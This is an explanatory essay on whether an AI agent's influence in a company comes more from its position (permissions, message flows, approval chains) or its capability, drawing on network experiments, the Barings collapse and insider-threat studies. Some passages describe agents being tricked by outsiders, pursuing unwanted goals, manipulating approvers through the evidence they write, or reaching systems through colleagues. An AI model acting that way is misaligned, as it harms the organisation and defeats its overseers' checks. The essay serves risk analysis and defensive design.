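# Position versus capability as the source of an AI agent's influence in an organisation

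## What position and capability mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages and running commands. Companies use agents to sort support requests, write and release software, and look things up for staff. An agent can do harm by mistake, because an outsider has tricked it, or because it pursues something its owner did not want. How much harm it does depends partly on its capability, meaning what it can do, and partly on its position in the organisation, meaning what it may access, who reads its output, who approves its actions and who waits for its approval. Knowing which matters more helps a company decide whether to focus on which model it installs or where it installs it.

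The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading companies still disagree. OpenAI defines an agent by its ability to do tasks independently, while Anthropic defines it as a model that directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's customers, uses a simpler definition, an AI system with tools that let it act. This definition is more useful here because it leaves open how independent the agent is. Under it, a model that issues refunds for a shop is an agent whether or not a clerk confirms each refund, and the clerk is part of the agent's position.

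### Capability and influence

Capability is what a model can do when it has the tools and access a task needs. A model that could find the fault in an unfamiliar payroll program, given the code and a way to run it, has that capability even if nobody ever gives it the code.

The "given" clause makes credentials part of an agent's position rather than its capability. (A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it use a system.) *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead counts an agent's tools and credentials as part of its technical capability. That is sensible for a system that decides which actions to authorise, but it would ruin a comparison with position. Handing a model the database password would make it a more capable model, and every effect of access would become an effect of capability by definition. The paper's main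 distinction, that holding a tool doesn't imply permission to use it, still applies when credentials are counted as position. A research agent may be able to compose a valid order to a stockbroker while the rules forbid it to place one.

Influence is the difference an agent makes to what the organisation does, through its own actions or through others who act on its output. Suppose a manager drops a product because of an agent's weekly sales summary. The agent has had considerable influence, even though it only wrote the summary. If the manager had already decided to drop the product, the agent had no influence on that decision, however many people read the summary. Influence is harder to observe than capability or position because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

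### Permissions, messages and approvals

Position covers an agent's place in three networks. The permission graph shows which people, programs and agents may read or change which resources. For example, it may let the payroll clerk but not the receptionist open the salary folder. The communication network shows who receives and uses whose messages or output. An agent that writes up the Monday meeting may have no special access, but everyone who missed the meeting works from its notes. The approval chain is the sequence of people or agents who must agree before an action takes effect, as when an expense claim goes to a manager and then to the finance office.

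Two old security rules apply to these networks. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a system should restrict users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access their assigned tasks require. Under separation of duties, no single person or program may both carry out and approve a sensitive action. In the example from NIST's *SoD* entry, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. One way to enforce this rule is to require any two different authorised users to act on an operation, one after the other.

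An agent can rank high in one network and low in another. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes one agent with few tools and no supervision, and another with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user. A line in an agent's instructions saying it is "only the triage assistant" may steer what it does, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* points out that such a line sets no enforceable limit. If the assistant holds the production password, that access determines its position, whatever its job title.

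### Direct reach and reach through others

An agent's reach is the set of resources it can change, directly or through others that act on its output. Suppose a software company has two agents. A triage agent sorts incoming complaints and is allowed to write only to the ticket queue. A deployment agent carries out the tickets and is allowed to change the code repository, the backups and the production database, which holds live customer data. The triage agent's direct reach is one resource, the queue. Its full reach is up to four, because the deployment agent may act on its tickets, for example by deleting old customer records and their backups.

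Everything difficult is in the words "up to". The deployment agent might refuse the ticket, or query it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, drew the relevant distinction for ordinary programs, long before language models. Permission is what a program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority is the effect it can cause, either directly or by way of permitted dealings with other programs. In their example Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob, and if she sends him copies he has authority to read the file without permission. How much authority Bob has depends on who holds which permissions and also on how Alice behaves. From the permissions alone one can work out only an outer limit, and knowledge of Alice's behaviour tightens it. The figure of 4 is an outer limit of this kind. (Their field uses "capability" for a reference that itself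 carries permission to use something, which is nearly the reverse of what AI researchers mean by the word.)

For a conventional program, reading the code can give the tighter limit. Nobody can yet tell by inspecting a language model which tickets it will refuse, so with agents the outer limit is often the only one anyone can defend. Capability also matters here, though the question looks like one of position alone. The permissions fix the outer limit at 4, but a stronger triage agent may write more convincing tickets and so get closer to it.

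Miller and Shapiro add that nobody has made clear whether least privilege means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The triage agent, for example, has only the one permission its job requires, so it would pass any review of permissions. Its authority is much greater, because it could reach the backups through one gullible colleague.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, extends the idea to companies with many agents. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another when the first can write to something the second can read and the two agents' resources are far enough apart, on a formal score, to matter. An agent's exposure then includes every action open to every agent it can reach along the arrows. Where two agents talk directly, Parisel assumes influence in both directions, since even a reply to an order can carry instructions back.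 This is a worst case for screening, and Parisel does not claim that every path amounts to command.

People can also use an agent to reach systems they can't access themselves. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who has no access to a repository but can read its contents by asking the company's agent, which does have access. The permission list still shows the developer as having no access.

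### The approver with no permissions

Another agent in this example checks software releases but has no permission to change anything. The company makes 50 releases each week, and 40 of them cannot go out until this agent approves them. A list of what each agent may change would show nothing for this one, yet it can hold up 80% of the company's releases or approve a bad one that it should have stopped. It cannot write a release, so its power is limited to what others propose.

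Parisel calls this gatekeeping and gives it, along with reach through others, as a reason why a permission-by-permission review falls short. Separation of duties creates gatekeepers on purpose. It stops the deployment agent from releasing on its own authority, but it also gives someone else a veto. That veto may be a weak check if the agent requesting the release also writes the evidence that the approver reads. Parisel treats this as a separate danger, "decision manipulation", which a permission list will not reveal either.

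### Hubs and leaves

When an organisation has more than a handful of members, it helps to measure how central each one is. Degree centrality is the number of direct links a member has. Betweenness centrality measures how often a member lies on the shortest paths between others. It is calculated by finding the fraction of shortest paths between each pair of other members that run through that member, then adding up these fractions.

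In a star-shaped network of five members, the hub talks to everyone and the four leaves talk only to the hub. The hub has degree 4 and each leaf has degree 1, so the hub is four times as central by degree. The four leaves form 6 pairs, and the shortest path between every pair runs through the hub, so the hub's betweenness is 6 out of a possible 6, or 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A leaf's betweenness is 0 because no shortest path between other members passes through it, so the hub's score cannot be stated as a multiple of a leaf's. The hub can delay, shorten or reword every message between two leaves, while a leaf cannot affect messages between other members.

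Both numbers are calculated from the map of links, which doesn't record what passes along the links or what people do with it, so neither number measures influence. A hub that forwards every message unread changes nothing, even though its betweenness is 1. A leaf has only one link but can change a great deal if it reports that the building is on fire. Likewise, the approver's 40 out of 50 is the share of paths to production that run through one agent, and it doesn't show whether that agent ever objects.

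### What security engineers and AI developers look at first

Security engineers tend to start from position. They hold that an agent's capability does no damage until a permission allows it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that however well an agent reasons or evades controls, it cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued, because that credential does not exist in the system. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that similarly capable agents can pose quite different risks depending on the tools, permissions and oversight a company gives them.

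This seems right for the withheld credential, but it does not cover a credential that a colleague left in a shared file, or what a persuasive agent can get an authorised person to do. A security engineer could fairly reply that these are also facts about position, and that a proper map would have included them. But few maps are complete, and a more capable agent may well discover more of what they leave out.

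AI developers tend to start from capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds capability thresholds in 9 of the 12 safety policies that developers had published, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk. This is reasonable, because a developer can test a model's capability before release but does not choose the position that each of its thousands of customers will give the model. Some of the dangers these policies address, such as help with making biological weapons, also don't depend on the model having a position in a company.

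Stein (2026) writes in *How are AI agents used?* that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools available to the agent determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. The distinction is reasonable, but a tendency to misbehave is different from capability, since a very capable model may behave well and a less capable one may behave badly.

### Holding one factor fixed

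Researchers can test whether position or capability matters more by varying one and holding the other fixed. They can measure the effect of position by placing the same model at the hub of a network and then at a leaf, and the effect of capability by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same permissions, colleagues and approver.

Observing companies isn't enough to separate the effect of an agent's capability from the effect of its access, because companies also give stronger models more access. For example, a hypothetical firm runs 100 agents on a strong model and 100 on a weak one, and gives broad access to 80 of the strong agents and 20 of the weak ones. With either model, an agent has a 10% chance of causing an incident in a year if it has broad access and a 1% chance if it has narrow access. On average, the strong agents will cause 8.2 incidents a year and the weak ones 2.8. Anyone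 who counts incidents by model will conclude that the stronger model is nearly three times as dangerous, even though the difference is due entirely to access.

Real access has grown in this way. Stein tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that tools that change things, rather than read or analyse them, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, while models improved a great deal. Stein measured use by downloads, which may not match what agents actually did. Inside Anthropic, the success rate of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, on staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking.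 That August, the company began to replace the user's approval of each action with an automated check by default, partly so that newer models could work for hours without interruption.

Habit, as well as capability, widens an agent's access, and it does so over the same months in which the models get better. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly, with no jump at each new model release. It also found that people let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions when they were new to it and in over 40% by their 750th session.

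Some companies tie an agent's autonomy to its capability by rule. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from ExxonMobil that grades agents on five levels of capability and five of permitted autonomy, and uses an agent's capability level to cap its autonomy. An agent at the third level of capability, a "junior operator", may at most act under supervision. The caps rule out 10 of the 25 possible combinations, all of them cases of a weaker agent with more freedom. This is prudent, but it means that a company following the scheme will never produce records of such cases, which are the ones a comparison of position and capability most needs. The records can also be biased the other way. The paper describes a data engineering agent that the company rated as highly capable and deliberately gave less autonomy. A firm that did this with all its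 best agents might conclude from its incident log that capability is harmless.

Position and capability can still be separated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can deliberately choose an agent's autonomy, which need not rise with its capability. An experimenter can therefore set it at will. However, swapping one model for another changes its tendencies as well as its abilities, so a stronger model that does more harm may only be worse behaved. The result also depends on how much the experimenter varies each factor. Access can go from none to full in an afternoon, so a large difference between hub and leaf positions is weak evidence that capability matters less if the models compared were released only three months apart.

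## Experiments on people and simple bots placed in communication networks

Psychologists ran experiments that varied only people's positions in a communication network long before AI agents existed. In the late 1940s Harold Leavitt, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sat groups of five students around a table with partitions that kept them from seeing one another. They could communicate only by pushing written cards through slots, and Leavitt blocked some of the slots to control who could write to whom. He described the experiment in his thesis and published it as a journal article in 1951.

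### Circle, chain, Y and wheel

Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, compared four patterns in groups of five. In the circle, everyone had two neighbours. The chain was a line from A to E, with C in the middle. In the Y, C had links to A, B and D, and E could write only to D. In the wheel, C had links to the other four, who could write only to C.

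Each group solved 15 puzzles built from six symbols. Every student held a card showing five of the six, and each card lacked a different one, so only one symbol, the answer, appeared on all five cards. If the cards lacked a triangle, a diamond, an asterisk, a circle and a square, the answer was the plus sign. A trial ended when all five students had thrown a switch to indicate an answer. The minimum was eight messages in every pattern, four to gather the information in one place and four to send out the answer.

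Leavitt divided 100 undergraduates into 20 groups, five for each pattern. After the experiment, he asked them whether their group had a leader and, if so, who it was.

| Pattern | Votes for leader at A, B, C, D, E | Fastest correct trial (mean of groups) | Errors per group, mean | Errors per group, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2, 6, 1, 2, 3 | 50.4 seconds | 16.6 | 14 |
| Chain | 0, 4, 12, 2, 0 | 53.2 seconds | 9.8 | 5 |
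| Y | 1, 1, 17, 1, 0 | 35.4 seconds | 2.6 | 1 |
| Wheel | 0, 0, 23, 0, 0 | 32.0 seconds | 9.8 | 4 |

In the wheel, 23 of the 25 members named the hub and the other two named nobody. In the circle, where every place is alike, only about half named anyone, and each of the five places received at least one vote.

These votes are evidence about the effect of position because nothing in Leavitt's procedure would have steered abler students to the central seat. He moved that seat to a different booth for each group, though he doesn't describe drawing seats by lot. If people are seated without regard to ability, those at the centre will on average be as able as those at the edge, so a consistent difference between them must come from the seat. For ability to explain the votes in the wheel, the ablest of the five students would have had to land at the hub in all five groups. With a one in five chance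 in each group, the probability of this was 1 in 3,125.

The evidence on speed is weaker. On the last puzzle the chain groups took anywhere from 28 to 220 seconds, and Leavitt concluded that he had not really tested the patterns for speed, since a dropped card could outweigh any difference between them. The wheel was clearly faster than the circle only when he compared each group's fastest trial. Even that result went against his theory. If the members of a circle swap cards in the right order, all five can know the answer after three steps, and no pattern of five people can do better. But none of the circle groups settled into a consistent routine, whereas the wheel groups hardly had to look for one because a leaf can write only to the hub.

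### What the hub could and could not change

In the wheel network, the student at the hub sent an average of 64 answers over the 15 puzzles, while each of the other positions averaged fewer than one. This doesn't show that the hub had much influence, in the sense of changing what the group did, because each puzzle had one right answer and any of the five students could have found it with the other four's information. When the student at the hub combined the information correctly, they sent the same answer that another student in that position would have sent.

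Most of the wheel groups' errors probably came from one hub's misunderstanding. As a shortcut, members of his group sent only the symbol missing from their card instead of copying out their five symbols. The hub mistook the single symbols for answers, threw his switch and passed them on to everyone else. The five wheel groups made 49 errors in all, 34 of them in one group, presumably this one. The other four groups averaged fewer than four errors each. Over the last eight puzzles, after the confusion had cleared, the wheel groups averaged 0.6 errors and the circle groups 7.6.

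So one student's misunderstanding might have caused one wrong switch at a leaf, but at the hub it caused several at a time. This was a failure of capability that position made much worse. It also explains why Leavitt found no significant difference in errors between places, because a leaf that trusted a wrong answer from the hub was recorded as making its own error. The circle groups made more mistakes but corrected 61% of them, a higher share than in any other pattern, perhaps because each member heard from two sides and could notice a contradiction.

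Members of groups in every pattern thought of this shortcut, which saved a good deal of writing. Both circle groups in which it appeared ended up using it throughout, but only one of the four wheel groups and none of the three Y groups did. In at least one wheel group, a member who suggested the shortcut was ordered not to use it. These numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that a good method found at the edge of a network is of little use until the centre accepts it.

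Not everyone who sat in the central seat became a leader. Some students in the middle of a chain tried to pass all the information to a neighbour and let the neighbour decide, and occasionally succeeded. Students at the centre of a wheel had less opportunity to do this.

### Three bots in a colouring game

Students differ from one another, and testing five groups per communication pattern doesn't average out much of that variation. Software solves this problem because an experimenter can put exactly the same program in any position in the network.

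Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for a game played in 230 networks of 20 places each. Every player chose green, orange or purple, and the group won when no two linked players had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours and could change their own at any time. They had five minutes and earned more for a faster solution. A few players had many neighbours, while most had few.

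Groups tend to get stuck in this game. Two linked players may both be green while each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Whichever colour either of them picks, one clash remains, so neither has a reason to change. Somebody has to make a choice that looks wrong locally before the group can get unstuck.

In most sessions, three bots replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the three places with the most neighbours, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random, and ran 20 sessions of each combination. The supplement to *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents* gives the results for all nine combinations. Each cell below shows how many of the 20 games the group solved and the median time,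 counting unsolved games as 300 seconds.

| Place of the bots | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours (centre) | 12 solved, 170.6 s | 17 solved, 103.1 s | 10 solved, 298.1 s |
| Fewest neighbours (edge) | 10 solved, 267.2 s | 13 solved, 159.3 s | 14 solved, 70.6 s |
| Random | 9 solved, 300.0 s | 11 solved, 269.1 s | 10 solved, 297.3 s |

Groups made up only of people solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Placing the slightly random bots at the centre cut this median by 55.6%, the only statistically significant difference from the all-human groups. The median also improved when the same bots were at the edge, and when bots at the centre made no random choices. Groups did somewhat worse than people alone when the bots at the centre were three times as random. These other three differences could be due to chance.

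A different combination, the very random bots at the edge, had the lowest median in the table. Twelve of those games were solved within 90 seconds, but six were never solved, and overall they did not differ significantly from the all-human games. Medians from 20 games can vary this much, particularly as some of the networks had only 6 correct colourings and others had thousands. The headline figure also needs caution, because with nine comparisons against the all-human groups, one may well look good by luck. Shirado and Christakis did first check that the groups differed overall, and the result for the central bots grew stronger once they allowed for how hard each network was. But the most relevant comparison here is between the same slightly random bots in the two positions, and groups solved 17 games with them at the centre and 13 with them at the edge. Counting solved games alone, chance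 would produce a gap at least that wide about 27% of the time.

How the bots worked is better evidence for position. Slightly random bots at the centre of the network shortened deadlocks even between people who had no bot as a neighbour. They made well-connected players more willing to try a colour that looked wrong, and poorly connected players less willing. The bots thus influenced people through other players, even though they could communicate only by showing their own colour. Bots at the edge were less likely to affect the network as a whole. Telling another 340 people which of their neighbours were bots made no detectable difference, though those games ran somewhat slower.

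In another 20 games, the researchers worked out a complete solution for each network in advance and held three central places at colours taken from it. Choosing those colours required knowledge of the whole network, whereas a bot saw only its neighbours. Groups with the fixed colours solved 18 games with a median time of 133.1 seconds, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the slightly random bots. Much more knowledge therefore produced no measurable gain at the same central places. This is a somewhat limited test of capability, because the fixed places could only keep their colours. A bot that knew the solution and could steer its neighbours towards it might have done much better.

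These bots date from 2015 and 2016 and could not persuade, lie or read a document, unlike the language models in more recent hub-and-leaf experiments. They show that a program with very little ability can affect a group from a central position, provided its behaviour suits the task.

A program can also change other people's positions in a network. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had bots intervene in people's choice of partners in a game where players decide whether to contribute to a common good. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game, and this intervention worked better than the other strategies they tried. An agent that sets up meetings or assigns tickets to engineers would have a similar power in a company.

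### Central people in real companies

Laboratory groups last an hour or less, and their members have no careers at stake. People in field studies do, but researchers don't assign their positions in the network.

In *Being in the Right Place* (1984), Brass mapped the work, communication and friendship ties among employees at a newspaper publishing company. The study covered 140 non-supervisory employees, according to *Power & Influence in Organizations*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about it. Brass measured how central each person was, how critical they were to the flow of work, and how many alternatives they had for receiving work and passing it on. These measures were strongly associated with how influential supervisors and colleagues thought the person was, and with later promotion to supervisor.

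Ronald Burt's work on structural holes describes people who are central in a network because they bridge a structural hole, a gap between two groups that do not otherwise talk. Whoever bridges the gap hears things from each side early and can choose what to pass on. For example, a company of eleven might have two teams of five, in which everyone talks to everyone on their own team, and one go-between who talks to a single member of each. The go-between has only two links, fewer than anyone else, but is on the shortest path between 25 of the 45 pairs formed by the other ten people. Burt's *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, a 2004 study of supply-chain managers at a large American electronics company, found that managers who bridged such gaps tended to have higher pay and better evaluations, and that senior managers rated their ideas more highly.

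Able people may have earned the central positions that Brass and Burt observed. If one engineer can always fix the build, colleagues will take their problems to her, and a survey will then find her both central and influential. If a less able engineer replaced her, colleagues might stop coming. Influence can also lead to centrality, because people like to know those who can get things done. Brass and Burt could measure some of these differences between people, but neither could assign people to central positions regardless of merit, as Leavitt did. Their findings are best read as showing that position and influence are also linked outside the laboratory, but not how much of that link position causes.

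David Krackhardt's 1990 paper *Assessing the Political Landscape* complicates the distinction between position and capability. At a small entrepreneurial firm, Krackhardt compared each employee's picture of who went to whom for advice with the actual pattern. People with a more accurate picture had a greater reputation for power, even after accounting for their formal rank and their own place in the network. An accurate picture of friendships brought no such advantage. Knowing the advice network is closer to a capability than to a position, since two people in the same position can know it unequally well, but what they know is entirely about positions. The causation could also run the other way, because powerful people may learn more about the network when others confide in them. For an AI agent, the finding suggests that read access to a company's mail could matter even if the agent can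 change nothing, because a capable model could work out from the mail whose advice people follow.

### The trader in the middle

The middle of a network can also be a poor position. In *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983), Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues had people bargain over points with the partners their network allowed, and the most central trader did not become the most powerful.

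The reason is easiest to see on a line of five traders, A to E, the same shape as Leavitt's chain. Two neighbours who make a deal split 24 points, and each trader can make only one deal per round. A can deal only with B, and E only with D. C, in the middle, can deal with B or D. Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other traders that pass through a position. C scores 4, B and D score 3, and A and E score 0.

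Every possible deal includes either B or D, so there can be at most two deals in a round, and at least one of A, C and E must go without. A can deal only with B, and will offer B 13 points rather than get nothing. C then has to offer B more than 13, or try D, who has a similar offer from E. Whoever misses out will offer more next time, and the bidding continues until A, C and E keep very little. Having two links helps C little because B and D can each deal instead with someone who has no other partner.

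In Leavitt's chain, by contrast, C was the leader more often than anyone else. The two kinds of network differ in what passes along the links. B can tell C about a card and still tell A, but a deal with C uses up B's only deal for the round. When members need one another's information to finish a common task, the person it flows through has power over the rest, but when they compete for partners, power comes from having partners with few alternatives, regardless of centrality.

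Both situations arise for AI agents. An agent that summarises each department's messages for the others has a position similar to the hub's in the wheel. An agent that approves 40 of a company's 50 weekly releases has power for the same reason as B, since the people who want those releases can't get them approved elsewhere. If the company added a second approver and either could approve a release alone, the agent would lose much of its power to block releases, even with the same permissions and model. However, a bad release would then have two chances of being approved.

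In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a contribution game on five different network layouts, from separate cliques to a random network. The layout had no significant effect on how much people gave on average. This result concerns whole groups rather than one member's position, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring influence from a network diagram.

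### An assistant that made employees more central

The laboratory experimenters kept the network fixed, or tried to, except in the game where bots intervened in people's choice of partners. Leavitt also ran the chain with some graduate students, and the two at the ends grew so frustrated that they pulled down the partitions. In a company, the network can shift when people's abilities change, and a recent experiment found that it does.

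Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant customised with the firm's knowledge, while the rest worked as usual. After three months, the employees with the assistant had become significantly more central than the others in both the collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that employees with the assistant gained about 7.8 collaboration links and 5.2 knowledge-sharing links each, compared with 1.1 and 0.8 for those without it.

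The effects varied with the job. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff. The specialists gained more as sources of knowledge, while the generalists gained more in the number of projects they carried out. The researchers suggest two explanations, though the experiment provides stronger evidence for the effects than for the reasons behind them. One is that the assistant made individuals more worth consulting. The other was initially that the assistant made collaboration easier by acting as a translator, and in a later version that it freed up time for collaboration.

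The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, according to the earlier version, the researchers randomly assigned whole teams, but according to the later one, they assigned individual team members. If they assigned whole teams, the experiment has 42 independent units rather than 316, and a few unusually sociable teams could affect the result. Second, when someone with the assistant starts consulting someone without it, both become more central, so this may explain part of the small gain among employees without the assistant.

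Here a change in what people could do changed their position in the network, without any change to the organisation chart. A comparison that starts a weaker and a stronger agent in the same position may therefore miss part of the effect of capability, if colleagues begin to copy the stronger one into more conversations. But these employees gained access to information at the same time as they gained capability. According to HCL Review, they could ask the assistant for customer histories, product specifications and past communications. Some may have become worth consulting because they had a better tool for thinking and writing, and others because they could now look things up. A third group using the same model without the company's records would have separated the two effects.

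## Barings Bank and the record of insider cases

Brass and Burt studied people who, as far as anyone knew, were doing their jobs, whereas investigators of fraud and sabotage study people who used their positions in a company against it. The investigators' files can show how much of the damage depended on access and how much on skill. Security specialists call these people insiders, a term that covers anyone who has or once had permission to use an organisation's systems.

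One of the best documented insiders is Nick Leeson, who bankrupted Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, from its Singapore office in February 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision conducted the official inquiry and published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented the findings to Parliament and said Leeson's losses had reached £827 million (Hansard, 1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) gives £927 million, which includes the cost of closing out his trades. The inquiry's account has gaps because Leeson refused to take part and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore. The Board could not establish his motives or whether he acted alone.

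### Trading and settlement under one manager

Leeson joined Barings in 1989 as a settlements clerk, according to *Collapse of Barings*, published by Singapore's National Library Board. A settlements office, or back office, records a firm's trades, checks them against the exchange's records and pays what the firm owes. In 1992 Barings sent him to Singapore to run the back office of a subsidiary that dealt in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Within months he had passed the exam that allowed him to trade, and by the middle of 1993 he was the subsidiary's general manager. He kept control of the back office after he began trading, according to *Derivatives Debacles* (Kuprianov, 1995).

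Nick Leeson was betting on the direction of the Nikkei, a Japanese share index, and mostly losing, but managers in London believed he was exploiting small price differences between exchanges. Under that strategy, if a Nikkei future cost 19,000 in Singapore and 19,010 in Osaka, he would buy in Singapore, sell in Osaka and keep the difference of 10 whichever way the index moved.

To hide a losing bet, Nick Leeson had to keep it out of the accounts that managers in London read. He also had to find cash, because an exchange collects money from a trader as a position loses value. His control of the back office helped him do both.

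Leeson kept his bets in account 88888, which he had opened in July 1992 to record his staff's trading errors, and he told his clerks to omit it from their reports to London. His staff also recorded fictitious trades between this account and the bank's legitimate ones. For example, if a legitimate account had earned nothing one day, the books could show it selling contracts to account 88888 for £1 million more than it had paid for them. The legitimate account would then show a £1 million profit and account 88888 a £1 million loss, though the bank would be no richer. London saw only the profit. According to inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister, the staff brought the hidden account back to about zero at the end of each month by entering a payment that Barings was supposedly about to receive, and they later reversed the entry.

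The Independent reported that Leeson offset the hidden account's position against another account's in his daily report to the exchange, which reduced the deposit the exchange required. He asked Barings for the rest of the cash he needed. The London office sent money without checking his requests against any known trades, and by the end the subsidiary had received £742 million, more than twice the group's reported capital.

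A trader with no control over the back office could have placed the same bets, but someone else would have received the exchange's records for account 88888 and could have asked whose it was. Separation of duties is meant to make that kind of check possible. Barings finally ran something like it in February 1995, when it sent Tony Railton, a settlements clerk, from London. Railton found a $190 million gap in the subsidiary's accounts and spent more than a week trying to get a meeting with Leeson. When they met on 23 February, Leeson excused himself after a few difficult questions and left the country that night.

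Railton, a clerk doing routine work who did not work for Leeson, took less than three weeks to end a deception that had lasted two and a half years. It had become much harder to hide by then, and he might have needed longer in 1993. He was still too late to save the bank. Leeson's cumulative losses were £208 million at the end of 1994, which the bank might have survived, and £253 million on 6 February 1995, when Railton's party flew out. They more than tripled over the next three weeks.

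### The warnings and the skill involved

The previous summer, Barings' internal auditors had recommended that Leeson give up the back office, because he could both make trades and decide how his staff recorded them. But they also warned, in a report quoted by The Independent, that losing him to a competitor would speed the decline of the subsidiary's profits. Barings never carried out the recommendation. In an early draft, the auditors had also proposed comparing the money sent to Singapore with the deposits the exchange had demanded. Leeson objected that this was cumbersome and unnecessary, a senior manager agreed, and the auditors dropped it.

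Another sign was that supposedly riskless trading at one point brought in more than 60% of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives business. Managers thought that much of the money going to Singapore was loans to clients, yet they never asked why they were lending over £300 million against about £31 million of collateral. On 5 January 1995 the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million discrepancy in account 88888, according to The Independent. Some information about the account was available in London, but nobody analysed it. This weakens the case that Leeson's two jobs fully explain the failure. Other people had enough access to catch him and did not use it, so a separate back office would have helped only if its staff had been more willing to investigate than their colleagues in London.

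Clarke described the concealment as "complex and systematic", while The Independent judged that Leeson traded "rather amateurishly". Both descriptions seem fair, since hiding trades and making money from them are different skills. Leeson knew from his years as a clerk which records the back office kept and who looked at them. He was also good at talking his way out of trouble. In January 1995 the external auditors found a shortfall of about £50 million, and he told them that an American broker, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, owed Barings the money. Barings' own credit staff thought the broker was worth $3 million at most. Leeson supplied a forged confirmation that carried the header "Nick and Lisa" from his home fax machine. The auditors heard four versions of the story but cleared the item within a week.

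This took nerve and a clerk's knowledge of bookkeeping, but no rare ability. The Board likewise concluded that the complexity of the business was not to blame. Capability still mattered in one respect, because a less convincing man might have lost control of the back office in 1994. Leeson's position let him invent profits, which made his managers reluctant to change his role.

### Bank fraud and computer sabotage

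A single spectacular case may be unusual, so it helps to look at many cases. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published two studies of incidents from 1996 to 2002, both titled *Insider Threat Study*. Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004) examined 23 incidents at banks and other financial firms, involving 26 insiders. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents of sabotage across several industries. In both studies, the researchers worked backwards from the damage in each case, using court records, investigators' files and interviews, but the two sets of results look almost contradictory.

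| | Randazzo and colleagues | Keeney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Any insider incident in finance | Sabotage or harm to a person as the main goal |
| Insiders in technical jobs | 23% | 86% |
| Administrator access | 17% | 57% when hired, and 33% more had other privileged access |
| Still authorised at the time | 78% of incidents | 43% of insiders |
| Simple methods | 87% of incidents used simple, legitimate commands | 61% used only unsophisticated methods |
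| Most common motive | Money (81%) | Revenge (84%) |

Most of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their cases. The banking study contains 15 frauds, 4 thefts of intellectual property and 4 acts of sabotage, all committed by technical staff in the case of sabotage. Randazzo and colleagues write that the four saboteurs were the only insiders in technical jobs, but they also report that 23% of the 26 insiders, or six people, held such jobs. Whichever number is right, all of the saboteurs within this one industry held technical jobs, compared with at most 2 of the other 22 insiders.

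This is probably because different jobs give access to different things. Someone who wants money needs to change a record that is worth money, and a bank gives that power to clerks, sales staff and traders. For example, two credit union employees whose jobs included updating credit reports took payment for removing bad entries and adding good ones, and the fraud cost more than $215,000. Wrecking a computer system requires control of it, which a company gives to its administrators. Slides that Carnegie Mellon University (2006) prepared from a larger set of 116 cases fit this account. They describe the typical fraudster as a non-technical employee who used only legitimate commands under his or her own username.

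In the banking cases, technical skill was also a poor predictor of the size of the loss. One employee wrote a logic bomb, a hidden program set to run at a chosen time. It deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers, and repairs cost about $3 million. A currency trader who falsified records to hide his losses cost his bank more than $600 million.

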